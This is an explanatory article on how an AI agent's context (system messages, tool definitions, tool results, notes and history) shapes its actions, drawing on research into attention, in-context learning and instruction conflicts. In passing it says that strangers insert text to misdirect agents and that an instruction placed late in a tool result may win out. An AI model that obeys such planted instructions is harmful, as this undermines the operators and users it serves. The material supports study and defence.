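# Context in AI agents: how instructions, documents, tool results and policy shape each decision

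## What counts as an agent's context at the moment it acts

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. These agents write code, answer customers, search the web and handle office mail. Each action depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training fixes, and they encode the knowledge and tendencies the model has before it receives any input. The context is all the text or other input, such as images, that the model receives in the call that produces the action.

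Editing one sentence can change an agent's context, while changing its weights means training the model again. The people who run agents therefore put instructions, documents and written rules in the context, and strangers who want to misdirect an agent try to insert their own text. How far such text steers an agent, and whether written rules can govern it, depends first on what the context contains when the agent decides.

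Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines context in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as the set of tokens that go into a model when it generates output. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The definition applies to one call to the model at a time. An agent may make hundreds of calls for a single request, and the context changes from one call to the next, so whether the agent had a rule in its context can only be answered for a specific call.

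### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user types a request, the harness (the software around the model) joins it to standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to run a program. After a tool call, the harness runs the program, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again.

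In Bolin's example, the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model produces some reasoning and a call to a command that prints the file. The next request contains everything from the first one plus the reasoning, the call and the file's contents. Codex keeps the old text as an exact prefix of the new so that the servers can reuse their earlier computation. If the user changes the agent's permissions halfway through, Codex therefore appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old one in place, so the context then contains both.

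All this resending is necessary because each call is stateless, meaning the model has no record of earlier calls except what the new context repeats. Anthropic tells developers that its Messages API, through which programs call Claude, keeps no state by default, so they must send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI's servers can store an earlier exchange for a developer, but Codex leaves that option off, partly to suit customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Storing the exchange reduces network traffic, but the model still has to process the history.

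*Messages examples*, an older page of Anthropic's documentation, explains that a developer can write Claude's earlier replies in a conversation. The model has no separate record to check them against.

### The same thing in symbols

Two lines of notation capture the loop:

```
a_t ~ π_θ(a | c_t)
c_t = A(s, d, h_t, r_t, o_t, n_t, q)
```

The index t numbers the calls, a_t is the action at call t, and c_t is the context for that call. The weights are θ, and π_θ is the function that assigns a probability to each possible action a given the context. The sign ~ means that the system draws the action at random according to those probabilities, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

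In the second line, A is the assembly function, the harness's procedure for picking, formatting and ordering the pieces. They are the system message s, which holds the operator's standing instructions; the tool definitions d; the history h_t of earlier messages, reasoning and actions; retrieved text r_t, copied from a larger document store; tool results o_t; saved notes n_t; and the user's task q. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning this notation comes from, π is called a policy. From here on, "policy" means only written rules about what an agent must or must not do, and π is called the decision function.

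*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an early and much-copied design for agents that alternate reasoning with action, treats context as the full record of observations and actions so far, with no separate assembly step. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes context as an assembly of components whose total length cannot exceed the context window, the most the model can take in one call. Anthropic gives the window for Claude models as 1 million or 200,000 tokens. Bolin notes that in OpenAI's models the output has to fit in the window too.

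When there isn't room for everything, someone must decide what goes into the context. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, calls this context assembly, which also covers how the pieces are ordered and prioritized and how trusted text is separated from untrusted text. Published descriptions of agents rarely include these choices. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026), in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, show three agents that all fit the label "ReAct" but assemble their contexts differently. One drops past reasoning from the history, and another moves the tool list from the first message to the last.

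### From prompt engineering to context engineering

For a chatbot that answers one question, A hardly matters, because the context is the prompt. Writing that prompt well, which people called prompt engineering, is largely a matter of wording. In January 2023 Riley Goodside, an early prompt engineer, divided the craft into "context engineering", selecting and preparing relevant material, and "prompt programming", writing clear instructions. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the remark on his blog.

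The term "context engineering" caught on more than two years later, when agents had made selecting the context a larger job than wording the prompt. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published on 12 June 2025, described it as the next level after prompt engineering, because a running system has to do it automatically. Eleven days later, *The rise of "context engineering"* (Chase, 2025) defined it as building dynamic systems that give the model the right information and tools in the right format. That same week, Willison (2025) collected the endorsements that were spreading the phrase, from Shopify's chief executive Tobi Lütke and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison had liked the term "prompt engineering" but concluded that most people had come to hear it as a pretentious way of saying "typing things into a chatbot".

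People who use the term "context engineering" disagree about how much it covers. Goodside made it a part of prompt engineering, and Chase does the reverse. Peleg Pelc and colleagues use "prompt engineering" for the wording and "context engineering" for the choice and placement of information. The work is older than the term. Chase says that people building agents had already been doing it for a year or two, and *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) treats it as a much longer effort to close the gap between what people intend and what machines can interpret.

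### What goes in

The components differ in who writes them and how long they last. The table shows the usual arrangement, but individual harnesses depart from it, sometimes in important ways.

| Component | Who writes it | When it enters | How long it stays | Role that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The agent's developer or operator | Before the first call | Every call in the session | System or developer |
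| Tool definitions | Whoever made the tool | Before the first call, occasionally later | While the tool is on offer | Usually none; they travel in a separate field |
| Task | The user, a timer or another agent | At the start of a turn | Until the harness shortens the history | User |
| History | The user and the model itself | After each call | Until the harness shortens it | User and assistant |
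| Tool results | A program, or the author of the page or file it opened | After each tool call | Often the first thing a harness clears | Tool, sometimes user |
| Retrieved text | The documents' authors; a search picks the passages | Before a call, or when the agent asks | Sometimes a single turn | User, system or tool |
| Saved notes | Usually the agent, at an earlier time | At the start of a session, or when the agent opens them | Indefinitely in storage; in context only once copied back | Varies |

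The role tag on a message does not establish who wrote it. In Codex, the context starts with a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, the tool definitions, instructions specific to the model, and a developer message about the sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run. Up to two messages with the user role come next, though the user did not type them for the occasion. One gathers project instructions from files, and the other gives the working directory and the command shell. The message that the user typed comes last.

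Peleg Pelc and colleagues found other cases where text the user didn't write appears under the user role. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, adds reminders about its planning mode to the end of the user's latest message. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, sometimes starts on a timer and receives its instructions as a user message, although nobody has asked for anything. In MINT, a benchmark for agents, tool results arrive under the user role. A model's training determines how much weight it gives each role when two of them conflict.

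Coding agents also read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. The agent can write part of these instructions itself. Barba (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, advises researchers to have the agent draft the file from the project's code and then to add what the code cannot show, such as which data files are off limits.

Tool definitions are easy to forget because they don't appear in the conversation. Each consists of a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. The definition of Codex's shell tool, for instance, states that it runs a command and returns the output, and it has fields for the command, the directory and a time limit. Bousetouane points out that a definition's wording affects whether the model calls the tool at the right moment and how it interprets the result. The list of definitions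 also limits what the agent can try to do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose harness gives each subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for one job) only the definitions on that subagent's list. Anthropic now also lets developers change the list during a conversation by adding or removing tools.

Readers also tend to overlook the model's own earlier reasoning, which is part of the context. Yao and colleagues treated a thought as a kind of action that has no effect on the outside world but changes the context, since the next call includes it. With Google's PaLM-540B, now an old model, agents that wrote out thoughts did slightly better than agents that only acted: 27.4% against 25.7% on questions that require several Wikipedia passages, and 60.9% against 58.9% on checking factual claims. When Peleg Pelc and colleagues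 later removed past reasoning from the history of a MINT-style agent, it did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on code.

Whether a model's earlier reasoning stays in context depends on the product. Anthropic keeps it by default on newer Opus and Sonnet models, but the API removes it on older ones and on all Haiku models. Two Claude models can therefore receive the same conversation and work from different contexts. Codex sends its reasoning back to OpenAI in encrypted form with a readable summary, so the user can't read part of the context that their own computer sends.

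*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a memory store and what the harness retrieves from it at step t. For notes and documents, only the retrieved part is context. Anthropic describes a Claude agent that played Pokémon for thousands of steps, kept running tallies in a notes file and read that file after each reset to pick up where it had left off.

Text can also be removed from an agent's context. Harnesses replace old history with summaries (compaction), and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an API feature that can clear old tool results or reasoning just before the text reaches the model. A saved transcript may therefore include passages that the model did not have when it acted, which matters to anyone using it to work out why the agent did something.

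### What stays outside

The weights affect every action, but they are not context. In the notation, θ has no subscript t because nothing the agent reads during a task changes the weights. A model may know a country's capital from training or find it in a document, and the answer alone does not show which. To separate the effects of weights and context, an experimenter has to keep one fixed. Bousetouane kept the model fixed and gave it poor, structured and hardened versions of the context. He found that better grounding in source material went with fewer invented facts, and clearer tool definitions with better use of tools. The study used evaluation software made by his employer, ProofAgent.ai, so the size of the effect deserves some caution, but there is much less doubt that context alone can change behaviour.

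The contents of an unopened file are also outside the context. Many agents hold only a file's path until they need the contents. The path is in context, but it only hints at what the file contains, so an agent that acts on it without opening the file is guessing. Anthropic gives the example of a file called test_utils.py, which suggests a different purpose in a tests folder than it does among the core code.

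A tool result can likewise differ from the current state of the thing it describes. If a command reports that a server is healthy, that report stays in context unchanged even if the server fails a minute later. Descriptions of the agent's own limits are also separate from the limits themselves. In Codex, the context includes a message describing the sandbox, but the sandbox itself is software. Bolin warns that the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

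The user may also want things they have not said. "Models are not mind readers," as Chase puts it, and he believes that most agent failures now come from missing or poorly presented context more than from weak models. He gives no count of these failures, and his company sells tools for inspecting context, but the distinction is useful because missing or poorly presented context needs a different fix from a weak model.

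An agent also doesn't see what is in another agent's context unless it is passed on. OpenDev's subagents each start with a fresh context, and Anthropic reports that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Yan describes how this can go wrong when two subagents split the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't match. Neither could see the other's work. Yan recommends passing on the full record of what each agent has done, at least while it fits in the context window.

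### An invented example: the office agent

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that can search files, open them, look up contacts, send email and ask the user questions. Its system message includes the sentence "Do not send email to any address outside the company." No software enforces this rule, and the email tool accepts any address. An employee, Priya, writes, "Please forward the signed Halden contract to our outside lawyer, Tom Reyes, before noon."

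The agent makes three calls to find the contract, open it and look up the lawyer. At the fourth call, it has to decide whether to send the email. The example is made up, including the token counts, but the proportions are plausible.

| Item in context at the fourth call | Role | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System message, apart from the email rule | System | 890 |
| The email rule | System | 10 |
| Definitions of five tools | None | 1,100 |
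| Saved note: Priya likes short cover messages | User | 40 |
| Retrieved handbook passage on filing contracts | User | 450 |
| Conversation from earlier in the morning | User, assistant | 1,300 |
| Priya's request | User | 20 |
| The agent's reasoning and tool calls so far | Assistant | 350 |
| Tool result: list of matching files | Tool | 200 |
| Tool result: full text of the contract | Tool | 9,000 |
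| Tool result: Reyes's contact record, with an outside address | Tool | 60 |
| Total | | 13,420 |

One way to find the item that decides an action is to remove items one at a time and check whether the action would change. This example assumes a model that follows its instructions, which real models do only some of the time. With the full context, the agent does not send the contract and tells Priya why. It still does not send it without the contract's text, which is two-thirds of the context. Removing the contact record probably does not change the outcome either, because Priya has called Reyes an outside lawyer. If she had written only "Tom Reyes", the agent would have needed the record to know that his address is outside the company. Without the rule, which makes up less than a tenth of one percent of the context, the agent sends the email.

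Some relevant facts are not in the table. Priya's head of legal approved the transfer by telephone at nine o'clock. A file on the shared drive, which the agent has not opened, lists the law firms exempt from the email rule, and Reyes's firm is on it. The agent's refusal is reasonable given its context, but the company does allow the transfer. If the agent used its fourth call to search the drive for exceptions and its fifth to open the file, the list would be in the model's context at the sixth. The agent could then send Reyes the contract, even though the weights, the request and the rule had not changed.

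## How a model turns its context into an action

A language model writes an action one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the end of the text, and the computation runs again until the message or tool call is complete. The probability of a whole action is the product of these smaller probabilities:

```
π_θ(a | c) = p(w_1 | c) × p(w_2 | c, w_1) × p(w_3 | c, w_1, w_2) × ...
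```

Here w_1, w_2 and so on are the tokens that spell out the action a. A few of them often determine most of the decision. In the office example, much depends on whether the model writes the name of the email tool or begins a reply to Priya. The email rule, ten tokens out of 13,420, has to change the probability of that choice.

### Attention

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revise the vectors in a stack of layers. Attention is the operation through which earlier tokens affect later ones. For one position in the text, it has four steps:

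1. The network multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of trained weights, which gives a *query*. Two more matrices give a *key* and a *value* for every token up to that position.
2. The network multiplies the query and each key number by number, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the key's length. This gives each token a score, which is high when its key matches the query.
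3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 0 and −10, the output would be about 5.8, fairly close to the value of the best-matching token. The usual formula does this for all positions at once, with Q, K and V standing for the stacked queries, keys and values and d for the length of a key:

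```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V
```

*The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) compares the operation to a kernel smoother, a statistical method that estimates a value by averaging known values, with the most weight on the most similar cases.

Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. The layer adds the results to each position's vector and then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

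### Dilution

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes a share from the others. Take one relevant token with a score of s, and n distractors that all score 0. Since e to the power of 0 is 1, the relevant token gets this weight:

```
weight = e^s / (e^s + n)
```

When s = 8, the weight is about 0.75 with 1,000 distractors, 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 100,000. In the office agent's context, one key token of the email rule would get a weight of 0.18. Deleting the contract would raise that to 0.40, even though the contract's text doesn't affect whether the rule applies.

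Real models do much better than this single-head sketch. One reason is that training can make the scores larger. Holding the attention weight at 0.75 takes only 2.3 more points of score for every tenfold increase in distractors, or a score of 12.6 at 100,000 distractors. Models also have many heads in each of many layers, and one head can put nearly all its weight on a few tokens while others average over the whole text. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) recorded the highest attention in any head because an average over all heads could hide an effect present in only a few. Information can also arrive in several steps. The vectors of later tokens can already carry what the rule said, and an agent that restates the rule in its reasoning puts a new copy near the end of its context.

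The sketch underestimates the effect of distractors because it gives them all a score of 0, and some real distractors score higher. A token that scores 7 gets as much weight as 1,097 tokens that score 0 combined. Ten tokens that score 7 would cut the relevant token's weight to about 0.21, even with no other text present. By this arithmetic, a few outdated versions of the email rule could reduce that weight more than a long contract would.

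### Context as evidence

The arithmetic of attention doesn't explain why training would produce weights that make a written rule lower the chance of sending an email. One influential explanation is that the model uses its context as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) to account for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For instance, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

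They suppose that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as being a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. A model can't predict the next word well without inferring the concept from the words so far, and it makes the same inference when it receives a prompt:

```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)
```

The prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that as examples accumulate, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero and the prediction becomes as accurate as it can be. Their proof assumes that hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unobserved states) generated the training documents. It also requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the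 error from joining unrelated examples in a prompt, something ordinary documents rarely do. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt, with better results from more and longer examples.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to an agent in terms of odds. It multiplies the prior odds of an action by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the new evidence favours that action. Suppose that without any policy in context, the odds of an agent refusing a certain request are 1 to 20, or about 5%. If a policy line is 100 times as likely to appear in texts where the assistant refuses as in texts where it complies, adding it raises the odds to 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, which is an 83% chance of refusal. If training had made refusal much rarer, with prior odds of 1 to 2,000, the same line would raise the chance only to about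 5%. So a sentence that works well with one model may have almost no effect on another.

In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

```
log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio
```

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested how examples in the context change Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The researchers gave the model up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as someone with a certain trait would, such as narcissism or a belief that life has no meaning. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer that fitted the trait rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off. Adding a fixed amount to the log odds with each example produces this shape. For instance, if the odds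 start at 1 to 20 and each example triples them, the probability goes from 5% to 13%, 31%, 57% and 80%.

In the experiment, each further example counted for a little less than the one before. With that adjustment, the formula's predictions for settings left out of the fit closely matched the model's actual probabilities (correlation 0.98). This result is for fairly small models, choices between two options and averages over many prompts. If agents behave similarly, an operator could add several sentences to a system message with little visible effect, then find that one more changes the behaviour sharply.

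### Where the Bayesian account fails

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the 2021 proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. The refusal example is also weak, because nobody can look up the likelihood ratio of a policy line, and inferring it from the agent's behaviour can make the account fit whatever happened. The sharper tests therefore use problems with a known right answer, such as predicting coin tosses.

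In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 generate imaginary further observations and read them back. This adds no information about the world, so it should leave a Bayesian predictor's forecasts unchanged on average. They found that in some settings the forecasts drifted as the imaginary data grew longer, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Those models are old now, but the problem matters for agents because their contexts fill up with their own output.

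Shuffling a set of examples also changes a transformer's predictions, even when the examples are interchangeable and their order should make no difference. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating but argue that the departure from it is small. After 256 observations, two Qwen2.5 models lost between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction compared with the ideal, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. On this evidence, Bayesian updating is a decent approximation of how models make simple predictions.

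Two predictions with the same probability can differ in how much new evidence changes them. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of landing heads. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how much weight a model gives its current estimate relative to new evidence. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses, then 16 more, and measured how far the estimates moved.

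When the context listed the 64 tosses one by one, the models treated them as worth between 20 and 53 observations. When it gave only the totals, which contain the same evidence, the figure ranged from 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figure was 58 to 67 in either format, although the answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and have to work out from the text each time how strongly the evidence supports it. An agent that reads "the server failed 3 of 64 checks" in a note may therefore be much more or much less ready to revise its estimate than one that has read the 64 results.

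### When context contradicts training

A model's context may contradict what the model learned in training. Farahani and colleagues studied such conflicts in three small models with 1 billion to 2 billion parameters. In one example, the models had learned that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but the context placed it in the Americas, "according to records". When the context stated the false answer confidently, as it did here, the models nearly always copied it. When the false answer appeared in a vague sentence unrelated to the question, they mostly recalled the true one. The instructions encouraged copying by telling the models to take the answer from the context if it was there. The researchers had also kept only questions on which the models could produce both answers. The copying rate is therefore a poor guide to how often models in general follow their context over their training.

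The researchers also intervened inside the models, using a technique known as steering. They averaged the models' internal vectors for relevant contexts and for irrelevant ones, then took the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference while a model was running pushed it towards recall, and subtracting it pushed it towards copying. Subtracting 3 times the difference was enough to induce copying, and this worked at several places in the input. Restoring recall required adding 30 times the difference, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the output less fluent.

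Copying was easier to induce in that sense, but steering toward it did not succeed more often. On one set of questions, steering Gemma2-2B at its best setting restored the true answer in 66% of cases and induced copying in 34%. For OLMo-2-1B, the smallest model, the figures were only 25% and 15%. Larger models may well behave differently, but the results suggest that once a model has begun to use a false statement in its context, having learned the truth in training does little to prevent a false answer.

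A model's trained knowledge can also introduce an error into the context. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) retells a case from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Pokémon Red. In the original game, the player has to bring a guard lemonade to get past him, but in the 2004 remake the drink is tea. The agent spent many hours looking for tea, probably because its training data covered the remake. Breunig calls this "context poisoning", in which an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it. He also describes "context distraction", in which the context grows so long that the model relies on it at the expense of what it learned in training.

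### Conflicting instructions inside the model

Two instructions in the same context can also conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. The models could follow each instruction on its own at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

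To find out how much the system role itself contributed, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and compared the results. The models fell into three groups:

| Effect of moving an instruction to the system message | Models | Change in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows it more often | Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma-4-E4B | +45, +20, +19 |
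| Little difference | Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-4-E2B | +2, −3 |
| The model follows it less often | Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models | −15, −26, −29 |

Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role. Its chat format merges the system message into the user's turn, which probably explains why the move made so little difference.

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message least, but its internal vectors suggest that it did register the conflict. From the vectors just before the model began to answer, a simple classifier could predict which instruction would win with an accuracy of 0.97. That figure is less striking because a classifier given only which conflict it was, how the messages were worded and which side had which instruction reached 0.80. The researchers also note that a model that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere.

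Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes the outcome. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of four conflicts, averaged the directions the classifiers found, and added the result to the model's vectors at layer 12. Compliance with the system message rose from 0.132 to 0.530, counting only coherent responses. Excluding incoherent responses matters because another setting seemed to reach 0.276, but 98.3% of its output was repetitive loops. The direction that best separated the two outcomes had little effect when used for steering, reaching only 0.156, so a signal that predicts a decision does not necessarily control it.

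The steering result comes from one small model and four conflicts, and steering had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements tested. All the instructions concerned format, wording or style, which software can check automatically. It is not known whether a similar direction exists for a rule like the office agent's ban on outside email. Still, the experiment makes it less likely, at least for this model, that rules are ignored because the system message gets lost among other tokens, since the model could still follow the message after a small change to its internal state.

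### The effect of total length

Dilution should make a rule harder to use as the context grows, and for several years models did get worse with length. Developers came to call this decline "context rot". Breunig recalls that when context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to 1 million with Gemini 1.5, some developers expected to put everything in the context and rely on the model to pick out what was relevant. Mai and Attia (2025) warned in *HELM Long Context* that a model could accept long inputs without using them well. Earlier long-context models had failed even to find a single planted sentence, a test known as a needle in a haystack.

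Newer tests are harder. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight identical requests with different replies, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the reply to the third request. The other seven replies are near misses of the kind that take the most weight in the dilution sketch. In OpenAI's scores for two earlier models, reproduced on the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.4's score fell from 97.3% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 36.6% at 512,000 to 1 million, and GPT-5.5's fell from 98.1% to 74.0%. The newer scores come from OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

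| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems right for this kind of retrieval, and it means context rot is not a fixed property of transformers. An agent following a rule has a somewhat different task, though. The test question identifies the passage the model needs, but the agent has to apply the email rule even though Priya's request doesn't mention it.

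Scores have also fallen more on tasks that require combining many scattered pieces of text. In GraphWalks, the context lists the links of a large network, and in one version of the task the model must follow them step by step from a starting point. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own results from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On an easier version, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens.

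## How order and position change what the agent does

The same text can lead an agent to different actions depending on the order it appears in. In the best-known example, from 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, an effect that became known as "lost in the middle".

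Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the loss for GPT-3.5 at more than 20 percentage points and repeated the test with newer models. They placed the right document at five different points among 20 and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did slightly worse when the right document was in the middle. Position mattered even less with thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers also examined 65 questions where thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases and had missed the most relevant document in 28%.

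*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) also concludes that the problem has largely disappeared in newer models, although they still lose accuracy on very long inputs. However, Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents in their rerun at random, so few of them can have been plausible alternatives to the right one.

All these tests measure whether a model can find a fact. An agent's context may also contain conflicting instructions, and their order can affect which one the agent follows.

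### Separating position, role and label

A system message comes first, carries the system role and usually reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these three features could be part of the reason. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built WhoWins, a benchmark that keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model.

Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five incompatible instructions, which can come from the operator, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one, the task is to write a response for an accounts page, and each source demands a different style for the field names, such as snake_case or camelCase. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to order three steps, or whether to carry out a restricted action. No option is better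 than the others on its merits. Code checks which instruction the reply followed.

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with thinking off and on, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, always reasons. This gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies. Unless noted otherwise, percentages here are shares of "decided" replies, which followed exactly one of the competing instructions.

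One experiment gave agents a user instruction that conflicted with a saved note. When both were in the same message as the task, the agents followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time. When each had its own message, they did so only 23% to 63% of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on, the rate fell from 86% to 25%, although the words and their order had not changed. A harness that merges two messages into one could therefore change which instruction an agent follows.

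| Family | First instruction wins, same message | First instruction wins, separate messages | Policy in the system message wins against a later instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (10 configurations) | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 (14) | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss (2) | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

The last column describes the usual layout of an agent's context, including the office agent's, where the email rule comes before Priya's request. Every Qwen model followed the request over the policy in most of these conflicts. gpt-oss, which received the policy in the developer message, followed the policy in most of them. OpenAI trained it to rank system and developer messages above the user's.

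Counting only decided replies overstates how often the gpt-oss models follow the policy, though. The two models took no action in 18% and 23% of their replies, most often because they asked for missing content. When replies that followed neither instruction are included in the total, gpt-oss-120b followed the policy 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%. On the same count, Qwen3.5-122B, which is about as large as gpt-oss-120b, followed it about 30% of the time.

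The position of the task also mattered. On Qwen 3, the later instruction's share of wins was 17 to 29 points lower when both instructions came before the task than when the later one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction to it.

### The same policy in a user message

To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers also sent the policy in a user message, with the same label ("Operator policy for this deployment") and still ahead of the content that conflicted with it. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the agent followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user message. The difference appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points.

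Moving a policy into the system turn may weaken it because the tool definitions are there, so the losses don't show that the system role itself is the cause. The chat formats of all three families write the tool definitions into the system or developer turn, so a policy moved there sits beside them, whereas the copy in the user message comes after them. No configuration showed a reliable loss in tasks about output format, which offer no tools for the task, although these tasks differ from the others in more ways than this. On gpt-oss, the developer message did better than the labelled copy by 11 to 14 points in format tasks, and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about ordering steps or refusing an action.

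Models followed the real system message more often when it came after the conflicting instruction. On Qwen 3, this order raised the rate of following the policy by 20 to 48 percentage points, but the rate exceeded half in only 3 of 10 configurations. gpt-oss followed a developer message sent last 88% of the time, compared with 54% and 63% for the labelled copy in the same position. If OpenAI's other models behave similarly, Codex's practice of appending a message when permissions change should make the model more likely to follow the new permissions. This method can't be used with Qwen 3.5, because its chat format rejects a system message that isn't first. A late position can also make a model more likely to follow a stranger's instruction in a tool result.

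Most of these instructions were single lines. For 50 of the scenarios, the researchers embedded each instruction in realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words or a page of dated notes. The policy's share fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. On the Qwen models, it rose in some cases and fell in others, dropping from 47% to 15% on Qwen3.5-122B with thinking off. The exact rates for one-line instructions are therefore a poor guide to a real deployment, even for the same model.

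Stating the priority explicitly worked better for the larger models. In another experiment, each instruction had a number, and the system message said that the lower number took precedence. When Qwen3.5-122B followed one of the two instructions, it chose the one with the lower number 76% of the time without thinking and 95% of the time with thinking. The smallest models did little better than chance. No configuration reached 95% once the researchers counted replies that followed neither instruction as failures.

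### Predicting larger conflicts from pairs

An agent may have to choose among three or more competing instructions. Five sources form only 10 pairs but can appear in 120 orders, so testing pairs would save a great deal of work if the results predicted how the agent chooses among larger sets.

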